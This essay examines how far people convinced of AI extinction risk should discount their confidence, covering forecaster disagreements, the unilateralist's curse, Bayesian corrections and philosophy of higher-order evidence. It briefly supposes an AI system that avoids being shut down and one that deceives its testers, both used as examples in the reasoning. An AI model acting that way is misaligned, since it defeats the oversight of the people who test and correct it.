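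It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of the people who recommended them worked for the charitable funder that paid for the project. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

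The concerned and sceptical groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

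A bubble can't explain this result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. An echo chamber doesn't seem to either, since people who had learned to distrust all outsiders would probably not have spent weeks working with them. The institute found that the two sides started from different assumptions about the world. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

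The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an organisation that tests AI systems would discover one that could, among other things, avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They disagreed less over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including mass deaths and very low well-being.

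The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. Opponents who work together also commonly change their views little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who did joint research with rivals. When asked whether they or their rivals had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

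Later events have not clearly favoured either side. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no relationship to how worried people were about extinction.

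The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as expected when errors partly cancel. But the superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI tests, and adding more superforecasters who made the same mistake wouldn't have fixed it. Sceptics can therefore share errors too, and an activist who knows 20 of them should be as careful about counting their opinions as independent evidence as about counting her friends'.

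### High-demand groups and the Zizians

In rare cases, a closed group has harmed its own members or other people. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people with ties to groups around that community that had become abusive or very strange. Some interviewees were Brennan's friends or former partners, so they spoke unusually openly, but this also meant Brennan wasn't a detached observer.

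One of the groups was Leverage Research, whose researchers spent hours probing one another's minds. Some of them came to believe in demons. Another group, a loose network of vegan anarchists nicknamed the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths.

Brennan and the interviewees blame several features of these groups. Isolation from old friends made odd beliefs seem more plausible. Many members were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep, and people this dependent on a group find it hard to object or leave. The stakes also seemed enormous. Someone who expects human extinction and can't find a useful job preventing it may join any project that promises to help, and then put up with almost anything there.

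Most of Brennan's interviewees thought that an abusive group's beliefs were the main problem, while scholars often treat those beliefs as excuses for control by the group's leaders. Brennan traces the Zizians' violence to their version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally), which held that a person should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for this seriously for years before the violence began. Brennan admits that any account of life inside the group is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask.

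Nobody has shown that the killings linked to the Zizians had anything to do with stopping AI. The violence Brennan describes involved a landlord, the police and a witness in a case against several members, and it would be a mistake to count it as violence by AI-risk activists. The man accused of murdering the witness seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog, so isolation and dependence may explain little about him.

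Brennan found that groups stayed healthier when they worked on something in the outside world, such as learning to program, than when they held ten-hour conversations about one another's motives. By this standard Stop AI looks fairly healthy. Its members deal with reporters, police and judges, and Kaufmyn came to it with a long history in other causes. But members can learn from a blockade only whether they managed to block a door, so it can't correct them if they are wrong about extinction.

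### Public argument and prominent scientists

AI-risk groups can reply that they argue in public, where anyone can answer them. Soares took objections from a Harvard physicist and then from the audience. Worried and unworried guests have argued their views on the same popular podcast. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses those interviews to identify which definitions, facts, causes and moral views they disagree about.

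The groups also have prominent scientists on their side. Field mentions the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Both have argued that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

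Activists who cite Hinton and Bengio are relying on people from outside their own circle who earned their reputations by helping to build AI. This is a good reply to the charge that the whole movement is an echo chamber. The scientists' errors may also have little correlation with the activists', at least if the scientists became worried through their own work and not through the essays the activists read.

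Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could sign the 2023 statement. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so about a fifth or more must have agreed with both. A few scientists, such as Roman Yampolskiy, are nearly certain of doom, but most of the support is for the weaker claim that the danger is serious. That support could justify an activist in raising her credence from negligible to perhaps 10%. If she is 95% sure, she has multiplied the odds by a further 171, and much of her evidence for that step may come from people who have read the same books as she has.

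## How much to discount for self-selection

An activist who is 90% sure of doom may have judged the evidence well, or she may be one of many people who looked at the same evidence and happened to overestimate the risk, while those who underestimated it stayed at home. A similar problem occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize tends to win it and pay too much.

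### The winner's curse

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who tried in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. A tract of seabed is worth about the same to any company, but nobody knows how much oil it holds, so each company relies on its own experts' estimates. Even if the estimates are right on average, some are much too high, and the companies that receive those bid the most. Winning therefore suggests that a company overestimated, and the more rivals it had, the more likely this is.

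Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested this on 419 business students, who bid on auction lots of coins and paper clips, each lot worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the typical winner lost about $2. Students bid in groups of 4 to 26 and knew how many rivals they had. They should have bid less in larger groups, but group size made no clear difference to their bids.

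People find this mistake hard to unlearn. Thaler describes an experiment in which 69 business students made offers for an imaginary company 20 times and saw their profit or loss after each offer. The seller knew what the company was worth and accepted only offers at least that high, so any offer above zero lost money on average. Only five students learned to offer a dollar or less. In another experiment, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their jobs, did no better than students.

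Bidders seem to overbid because they ignore what winning implies, not because they are too eager. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman with several theories of bidding. People bid 3.78 on average when fully rational bidders would have bid about 3. In a version where winning gave no reason to revise an estimate, they bid 2.03 on average, almost the same as the rational amount.

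Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more disputed. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey chapter, notes that economists have often argued about whether the curse exists. One study that Thaler cites found that only 22% of 1,223 Gulf leases were profitable. Another study of the same lease sales used different assumptions about prices and interest and found that the companies made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

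### The unilateralist's curse

A similar problem arises when people act for the common good, as protesters do, rather than buy something for themselves. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an act that any one of several people could carry out alone and that would affect all of them. Each person wants what is best for everyone but makes an honest error in judging the act. If the act is harmful, one person who wrongly thinks it beneficial is enough to cause the harm.

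When each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 20 people and a 5% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Nobody in this example is selfish, and their errors need not be biased toward acting or against it.

Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, a wealthy farmer who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm and make the place feel more like home. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

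A blockade could also harm people who had no say in it. If Maxime Fournes of PauseAI is right that blockades turn the public against the whole cause, his members bear some of the harm and can't prevent it. Nearly anyone can buy a chain and a padlock, so *N* is large. Suppose 5,000 people in a city have thought about blockading an AI company, that doing so would be harmful, and that each has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly deciding to do it. The chance that at least one of them will is over 99%. Needing several people lowers the risk, but if a blockade takes four willing people and they can find one another, the chance of a blockade is still about 73%.

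A person may join a blockade because she overestimates the danger of AI, how much good the blockade will do, or both. Correcting her estimate of the danger fixes only the first error.

### Remedies and their critics

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that harmful acts would no longer be too common if everyone did the same. The simplest of the several methods they suggest is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning first. But people can still disagree after a long discussion, as the worried and sceptical forecasters did after eight weeks.

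Someone who can't talk to the others can still adjust her judgement. Her decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so she should estimate the act's value as if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious she should be when the act's value and people's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 (a measure of how far values typically lie from their average). If she is the only person who could act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

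Alternatively, she can keep her opinion and let someone else decide, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." The decision could fall to a majority vote, existing laws or the tallest person able to act. Even the last rule would work, because tall people are no more likely than others to overestimate the act's value. If nobody can organise a vote, she can go by how she thinks one would turn out.

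Deferring to the law would rule out most blockades. However, Bostrom and colleagues admit that this can mean deferring to a biased procedure, and an activist who thinks governments have failed to control AI will say that the legal process is biased.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because it leaves out people who can't act only because they had already decided the idea was bad and never prepared for it. A vote inside Stop AI on a blockade has this flaw, since Holly Elmore and others who reject blockades aren't members. If PauseAI's members voted too, they would probably defeat the proposal.

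*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the curse applies only to people who act naively on their own judgement. In its example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether an act is good. If the act is harmful and each person relies on her own judgement, the chance that somebody does it is nearly 99%. A rational person would reason that her choice matters only if the other 14 have all held back. This would suggest that they all thought the act was bad, so she should hold back too. But if everyone reasons like this, the others' holding back is no evidence of what they think, and she again has only her own judgement to rely on.

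Mathematically, people can escape this loop if each person who thinks the act is good does it with a probability of about 15%. The chance that someone does a harmful act then falls to about 43%. If the 15 people took a majority vote, it would be less than 2%. So the objection narrows the range of people the curse applies to, but it also strengthens the case for voting.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already limit the damage. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. He considers the curse most serious for new technologies, badly regulated areas and small chances of disaster, and says future AI combines all three. His argument applies to companies that release AI systems at least as much as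 to protesters. Police can cut a protester's chain within hours, though any damage to public opinion would remain, whereas nobody may be able to recall a dangerous AI system.

Other critics think people already conform too much. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, points to people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, who did great good by acting against the wishes of those around them. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that outsiders might have voted for the leak, and that successes may be easier to remember than failures. The second reply also applies to Hornbein's list, since history books cover Tubman far more than people who acted alone and achieved nothing.

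### What an outsider should infer

Someone who knows only that the activist's estimate of the risk is unusually high should expect it to be too high, and by more the rarer such estimates are. If everyone has the same evidence and people's estimates differ only by normally distributed error, those in the top 10% have overestimated by about 1.75 standard deviations on average. The average is 2.06 for the top 5% and 2.67 for the top 1%.

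To turn this into credences, suppose that one standard deviation of error triples the odds, and that the evidence really supports a 20% chance of catastrophe:

| Group | Expected upward error | Odds too high by a factor of | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 standard deviations | 6.9 | 63% |
| Top 5% | 2.06 standard deviations | 9.6 | 71% |
| Top 1% | 2.67 standard deviations | 19 | 82% |

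A group made up of the top 1% would therefore sound very sure of doom in a world where the risk was 20%.

These errors are probably too large for an actual protest group. People differ in what they know, and if half the variation in their estimates comes from having better or worse evidence, the expected error is half as big. People also join for reasons other than their estimates. If friends, free time, protest experience and estimates all mattered equally and were uncorrelated, the 5% most inclined to join would have estimates only about one standard deviation above average.

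### What the activist already knows

The activist knows her own estimate, and this outsider does not. Suppose her estimate is 90% and everyone in her group had to be above 80% to join. Hearing that she joined tells an outsider something about her estimate, but it tells her nothing new because she already knows she is above 80%. She should correct for the chance that 90% is too high, but by the same amount as if she had never joined anything.

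Statisticians call a similar puzzle Dawid's selection paradox. Senn (2017), in *Thinking Statistically*, gives the example of a study of several treatments from which researchers pick the best. If they use Bayesian methods, combining its result with a prior estimate of how well treatments work, they usually don't need to discount the result further for having picked the best, even though it seems that they should.

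This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the answer can depend heavily on the prior estimate, as Senn (2008) points out in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. Researchers who aren't sure how well such treatments usually work can learn from the ones they didn't pick. If the other 19 treatments did nothing, the good result for the one they picked is more likely to be luck.

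For the activist, other people who have considered the argument correspond to the other treatments. She learns nothing from having passed the threshold herself, but she may learn a great deal from how many people heard the same case and didn't pass it. For example, if 100 careful people heard the case for doom and 95 were unconvinced, this is evidence that she has overestimated the risk.

### A formula for the correction

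Even a person acting alone faces the problem when she chooses between several options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. If an activist compares three equally urgent causes, and her errors about them are independent and normally distributed, she will overestimate the urgency of the one that looks most urgent by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler recommend a "disciplined skepticism", which means moving each estimate towards what she would have expected in advance. After that, she doesn't need to discount the highest estimate any further.

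She can do the same with her credence in doom. She needs a *reference estimate*, the probability she would start from before giving weight to her own assessment of the evidence. She also needs her *reliability*, *k*, a number from 0 to 1 for how far differences between estimates reflect the evidence rather than error. The correction is then:

corrected odds = (reference odds)^(1 − *k*) × (own odds)^*k*

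If *k* is 1, she keeps her own estimate, and if *k* is 0, she adopts the reference estimate. For example, suppose her credence is 90%, which is odds of 9, and the reference estimate is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. When *k* is 0.5, the formula multiplies the square roots of the two odds, which gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or 60%.

The formula comes from a model that uses the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. In log-odds, 20% is about −1.4, 50% is 0 and 90% is about 2.2. Let *t* be the log-odds that a faultless reading of her evidence would support. Before she reads any of it, she expects *t* to follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*, where *m* is the log-odds of the reference estimate. Her own reading gives log-odds *x*, which equal *t* plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance *w*. Her best estimate of *t* is then:

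*m* + *k*(*x* − *m*), where *k* = *v* / (*v* + *w*)

She starts at the reference estimate and moves a fraction *k* of the way to her own. A larger error variance *w* makes *k* smaller, so she moves less. Turning the log-odds back into odds gives the formula above.

The next table shows what becomes of a credence of 90%:

| Reference estimate | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
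| 5% | 76% | 41% | 13% |
| 20% | 81% | 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 85% | 75% | 61% |

These starting points are roughly the AI researchers' median in 2023, their average in the next survey and the Harvard audience's median before Nate Soares's talk. If the activist's reliability is 0.8, her estimate stays above 75% wherever she starts. If it is 0.2, her starting point affects her estimate more than anything she has read about AI.

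The discount is still large for an activist who starts out more certain. With a reference estimate of 20% and a *k* of 0.5, her estimate falls from 99% to 83%.

### Nobody has measured *k*

The weakest part of this calculation is *k*, because no study has measured it for beliefs about extinction from AI. Researchers can estimate the reliability of weather forecasters by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather, but no such record exists for human extinction. The values in the table are only examples, so they don't show that activists "should" be at 60%.

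Forecasts of nearer events provide only weak evidence. Accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to worry about extinction, so neither an activist nor a sceptic can claim a high *k* based on their side's record.

She could get a rough upper limit on the reliability of her method by testing herself. She would write down her estimate and her reasons, put them away for six months and then make the estimate again from scratch. If she got 90% the first time and 60% the second, with no important news in between, that would mean her method contains a lot of random error. If she got 90% both times, she would have learned less, because a flaw in a book she relied on would mislead her the same way both times, and she might also just remember the number.

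Reliability also differs between people. Someone who has checked the argument probably has a higher *k* than someone who only repeats it, even if both say 90%.

The activist also has to avoid counting disagreement twice, so her own estimate should be her reading of the evidence before she adjusts for what others think. If she first thought 97% and came down to 90% because many experts disagree, she should put 97% into the formula. Her reference estimate has to come from outside her group. If her own estimate is 90% and she uses her fellow members' average, also 90%, as the reference, the formula will return 90% whatever her reliability.

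The model also assumes that her errors are as likely to be downward as upward. If something raised the estimates of everyone in her group, the formula would remove only part of that increase from hers.

### Why comrades' agreement adds nothing

The fact that everyone a protester protests with has reached the same conclusion doesn't show that her judgement is reliable, because people who hadn't reached it wouldn't be protesting with her.

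Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and each person who reads the case for doom is independently convinced with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. A reader is then three times as likely to be convinced if the risk is high. If the activist picks ten readers at random and all ten are convinced, the evidence favors high risk by 3^10, or 59,049, to 1.

Now suppose she asks ten members of a group that admits only people already convinced that the risk is high. All ten will say it is high, even if it is low, so their answers are not evidence either way.

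If she also learns that these ten came from 40 people who read the case, the other 30 are evidence too. The probability that a reader is unconvinced is 0.4 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low, so each unconvinced reader halves the odds of high risk. Halving the odds 30 times outweighs tripling them ten times, and the evidence now favours low risk by about 18,000 to 1. The two would roughly balance if only 16 readers had been unconvinced.

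Real groups aren't quite so strict, because some members come with a friend and make up their minds later. The evidence from ten convinced members still shrinks quickly as the group becomes more selective:

| Who the ten convinced people are | What they are evidence for |
|---|---|
| All of ten random readers | High risk, 59,049 to 1 |
| Ten members of a group that convinced readers are 10 times as likely to join | High risk, 15 to 1 |
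| Ten members of a group that convinced readers are 100 times as likely to join | High risk, 1.4 to 1 |
| Ten members of a group that admits only the convinced | Neither |
| Ten of 40 readers, with the other 30 unconvinced | Low risk, about 18,000 to 1 |

García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, explain a distinction by the statistician Yekutieli that applies to the strictest group. If the truth is fixed and someone keeps drawing observations until one passes a test, the fact that it passed is not evidence about the truth. A reporter who stops people in the street until she finds one who fears extinction will eventually find one in almost any city. She learns something about the city only if she counts how many people she stopped.

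Both the 59,049 and the 18,000 in this example are far too large, because readers who rely on the same few books aren't independent. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 are invented. Nobody knows how many people the case for doom would convince if AI were fairly safe. If the case is so well written that it would convince half its readers whether AI is dangerous or fairly safe, the opinions of even a random sample of readers provide no evidence about the risk.

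It is also hard to know whom to count. The count should include only people who understood the argument and weren't persuaded. Most of the millions who haven't joined Stop AI have never studied the argument, and some of those who have are convinced but stay away for other reasons. A few people who should be counted were in Soares's audience. Kestin and Soares found that 65% of their respondents put the risk at 40% or more after the talk, so about a third were still below that.

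An activist's comrades can still give her evidence, even though their being convinced is not itself evidence. One of them might know a fact about AI that she hadn't heard, and she can check it for herself.

### Sceptics and company staff are selected too

Activists can fairly reply that the people they disagree with are also self-selected. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it, so those who do take such jobs will tend to be less worried. Many of them also own shares in their employers. Kestin and Soares mention that career choice could make AI researchers' estimates too low, but add that knowing the technical difficulties could raise those estimates.

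The effect of self-selection depends on how selective the field is. If the most worried tenth of people stay out of AI research and everyone else is equally likely to go in, the average researcher's level of worry is only about 0.2 standard deviations below that of the general population. If the field attracts only the least worried tenth, the gap is 1.75 standard deviations.

Suppose again that one standard deviation triples the odds, and start from the researchers' latest median of 10%. The corrected figure would be about 12% if only the most worried tenth had stayed out of the field, and about 43% if researchers came only from the least worried tenth. For researchers as a whole, the right figure is probably closer to 12%, since about a quarter of those surveyed put the risk at 25% or more yet still entered the field. Staff at the leading companies may be much more strongly self-selected,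 but few surveys reach them.

An activist who starts at 90% and has a *k* of 0.5 would end up at 53% if her reference estimate is 12%, and at 72% if it is 43%. Selection among the sceptics can therefore change her answer considerably, so she has good reason not to treat any one survey as neutral.

But it doesn't change *k*. Showing that AI company staff have a motive to play down the danger makes their disagreement less troubling, but it gives her no new reason to trust her own estimate. Similarly, if her neighbour's bathroom scale is broken, she may have less reason to worry that it shows a different weight from hers, but she still has to find out whether her own scale works.

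The same correction applies to the sceptics. The median sceptic ended the eight-week forecasting project at 0.12%. With a reference estimate of 10% and a *k* of 0.5, that sceptic should move up to about 1.1%, which multiplies the odds by nearly ten. With the same values, an activist at 90% should come down to 50%, which divides her odds by nine.

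## How much to discount for group polarization

The correction for self-selection treats an activist's 90% as a single reading of the evidence and ignores how she reached it. Suppose she remembers being at 40% when she joined her group, and is at 90% after a year of meetings with people who nearly all expect AI to kill everyone. She then reads about the experiments in which discussion made like-minded people more extreme. She learns nothing about AI from them, but they give her reason to think that her year of meetings would have made her more confident whether or not AI was dangerous.

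Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well a person has judged the evidence, not about the matter itself. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) contrasts it with an updated weather forecast, which may give someone reason to be less sure of sunshine tomorrow but no reason to think she reasoned badly yesterday.

### Does it matter where a belief came from?

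The activist can still state every argument for doom she has heard, and she has found no mistake in any of them. She might say that only the arguments matter, not who taught them to her.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes his belief and supports it. Similarly, an argument the activist heard at a meeting may have both changed her mind and given her a good reason to change it.

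The philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further. He thought that if someone's upbringing inclined her towards a belief that her evidence supports, she could "count it as a piece of luck". On this view, the activist should stay at 90% if her arguments are good enough, and be glad that she fell in with people who knew them. The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Kelly who went through Leon Festinger's papers) argued something similar about other people's opinions in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*. He found it unsettling that many people he respected rejected his thesis, but denied that this was a good reason to doubt it.

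Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks Dworkin's position leads to absurd results. Someone who believes that Portland is the capital of Maine, and then learns that a hypnotist gave her the belief, should doubt it as much as if she had seen Augusta marked as the capital in an atlas. The hypnotist's involvement isn't evidence about which city is the capital, but it shows that she would believe it was Portland even if it wasn't.

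Having arguments isn't enough to justify the activist's confidence, even though it distinguishes her from the hypnotist's victim. In another of Vavova's examples, a person discovers that her favourite biology textbook is badly out of date. She can recite everything in it, but she still has to ask which parts she would believe if she had learned the subject from another book.

### Arguments nobody looked for

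*Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (Kelly, 2008) explains how a person can weigh all her evidence fairly and still end up too confident. Kelly starts from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. People for and against the death penalty read the same studies, some suggesting that it deters murder and others that it doesn't, and the two sides ended up further apart. Psychologists call this belief polarization, and unlike group polarization, it doesn't require discussion.

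People in such experiments usually read the studies they dislike more closely than the others, and often find real faults in them. They also think harder about other explanations for the results. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. Someone who believes in deterrence takes this as confirmation and stops there, while someone who doesn't may look for another difference between the states that explains the gap, and may find a good one.

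Kelly argues that this search affects what each of them should believe, because how strongly a fact supports a theory depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows. Before Darwin, how well animals suit their surroundings seemed strong evidence of a designer. Once people could explain it by natural selection, it became weaker evidence, even for someone who hadn't decided between the two explanations.

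For example, suppose the activist reads that an AI system deceived the people testing it. She thinks a dangerous system would do this 60% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, so the report multiplies her odds that the system is dangerous by six. A sceptic reads the same report and wonders whether the test rewarded deception by mistake. If so, a harmless system might do it 50% of the time and a dangerous one 80%, and the report should multiply anyone's odds by only 1.6. The activist reasoned correctly from the explanations she had, but she never had a reason to look for the sceptic's.

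A group enlarges this effect. If 20 members each look for flaws in an objection to AI risk and share what they find, every member will know far more flaws than she could have found alone. But she won't learn of any flaws in the arguments for doom from the group if nobody in it looks for them.

Kelly doesn't think a person in this position is unreasonable as long as she doesn't know about it. He imagines that his only source of information about a man called Leopold is someone who passes on every bad story about him and withholds the good ones. He can reasonably think badly of Leopold until he finds out what his informant is doing. Then he has to raise his opinion of Leopold, although every story may be true. By the same reasoning, anyone who has read about belief polarization should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably strengthened.

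The activist can state every argument, but that gives her little protection, because Kelly could repeat every story about Leopold too. She also can't dismiss her year in the group by saying that she had weak reasons at 40% and has strong ones now. Kelly warns against this reply because the earlier belief may be part of why she found the later reasons.

But she doesn't need to take back everything. If she found a real flaw in a sceptic's argument, it is still a flaw, even if she found it only because she disliked the conclusion. She should mainly doubt the arguments for doom that she and her friends accepted without trying to refute.

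### When a cause gives reason for doubt

Everyone's beliefs have causes that have nothing to do with the truth, so it can't be right to doubt every belief that has such causes. Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard knew the same arguments but tended to reject it. He worried that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

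White thinks Cohen's worry is really about disagreement, namely that able people at Harvard reached the opposite view. If he is right, the activist has little left to correct. She already accounts for disagreement by moving her estimate towards that of people outside her group, and learning why she disagrees with them would give her no reason to move it further. Vavova replies that the worry is really that an unreliable process produced the belief, and that disagreement is only one way of finding this out. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, their beliefs would be suspect even though nobody disagreed.

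To show when such a worry is justified, she describes a woman who watches a video in a laboratory and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The woman takes the data as overwhelming evidence that they do, and buys her grandmother a dog. The experimenters then email her to say that hidden images in the video had primed half the participants to read the data that way, and that they can't tell her which half she was in.

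The woman can't argue that she must have escaped the priming because pets do help, since that relies on the judgement the email has put in doubt. If clear-headed readers of the data should be 90% confident and primed readers are no more reliable than a coin toss, she should be 70% confident. An experimenter can ignore the mere possibility that someone has primed her too, because she has no particular reason to think it happened, whereas the woman knows there was a 50% chance.

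Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. The activist has such a reason because she knows that her group resembles the ones in which opinions shifted in the polarization experiments. She can learn this by reading about the experiments and counting the sceptics at her meetings, without deciding anything about AI.

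The activist could still say that 40% and 90% are both reasonable responses to the evidence. Some philosophers believe that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same facts if they have different standards, for example about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. The worried and sceptical forecasters who argued for eight weeks may have differed in this way. Vavova answers that a person can fail to meet even her own standards. If the activist normally distrusts five-step arguments about the economy, but came to accept one about AI after a year among friends who accept it, she has some reason to think she has failed to meet hers.

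None of this settles how much she should lower her confidence. Vavova says that nothing very general can be said about the size of the revision, because it depends on how likely, how strong and how harmful the influence was.

### What she would have said before joining

An activist can estimate the discount by considering what she would have thought before she joined the group. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga proposed that when someone disagrees with an adviser, her confidence that she is right should match the confidence she would have had beforehand, given what she has since learned about the circumstances. Elga meant the rule for disagreements, but it also suits group polarization.

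A year ago, the activist thought there was a 40% chance that the danger was real. Suppose she had also estimated how many of 100 newcomers like her would be at 90% after a year in such a group, and her answer was 90 if the danger is real and 60 if it isn't. Now that she is at 90% herself, she should multiply her original odds by only 90 / 60 = 1.5, which takes her from 40% to 50%. If the group would have convinced every newcomer in either case, she should still be at 40%.

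Christensen explains why she can't improve on this by going over the arguments again. He imagines a student who has just solved a logic puzzle when a classmate tells her that her coffee contained a drug. People who take the drug feel no effect but get such puzzles right only half the time. Checking her answer won't reassure the student much, because the drug would impair the checking too. *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen 2011) defends the general requirement that people set aside the disputed reasoning when assessing their own reliability.

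The critics' best argument against giving peers' opinions equal weight is that it can waste good reasoning. Suppose two people share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, while the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 50%, and the evidence itself no longer makes any difference. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that holding a badly reasoned belief can then help make that belief reasonable. He thinks people should respond to both the original evidence and the opinions about it, which softens his earlier position by letting opinions count for something.

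On Kelly's view, what the activist should believe depends on whether her arguments are good. If they support 90%, she can stay above the 50% from the calculation, because the calculation ignores the content of everything she heard in the past year. But she can't tell whether they do, since an activist who had judged the evidence perfectly and one whose friends had talked her into a mistake would both say that they could state every argument and find nothing wrong. Kelly's point is a good reason for her to set her reliability above zero, but not to set it at one.

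If she does lower her credence, her view will be hard to defend in a debate, because she will be at perhaps 50% without being able to say what is wrong with the argument for 90%. Christensen accepts that the most rational response to evidence of one's own malfunction may violate some ideal of rationality. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, adds that on the more promising of two approaches, people would often hold beliefs that differ from what they think they should believe, and that this might not be a bad thing.

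### Can polarization be rational?

Some researchers argue that groups can polarize without anyone reasoning badly. If so, the activist might not have anything to correct.

The philosopher Erik Olsson has studied group polarization with computer simulations of people exchanging opinions. Each simulated person uses the rules of probability to revise her estimates of whether a claim is true and how reliable each source is. She trusts a source more when it agrees with what she already thinks and less when it disagrees. Groups whose members began on the same side became more extreme, even though every member followed the rules of probability.

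Limited memory can have a similar effect. In *Rational Social and Political Polarization* (2019), Daniel Singer and colleagues simulated people who share arguments but can remember only a limited number. When their memories are full, they forget the weakest argument against the view that the rest of their arguments support. Groups of these people split into opposed camps, but groups that forgot arguments at random didn't. Singer and colleagues think this way of forgetting is reasonable for people who can't remember everything. If the activist forgets like this, her ability to state every argument is less impressive, because she is stating only the ones she has kept.

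Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), finds that one cause of polarization is evidence that is hard to interpret. He uses a word puzzle in which a coin toss decides whether people see a string of letters that can be completed into a word, such as PL_N_T, or one that can't. People who find a word know how the coin landed, but those who don't can't be sure whether there is no word or they missed it.

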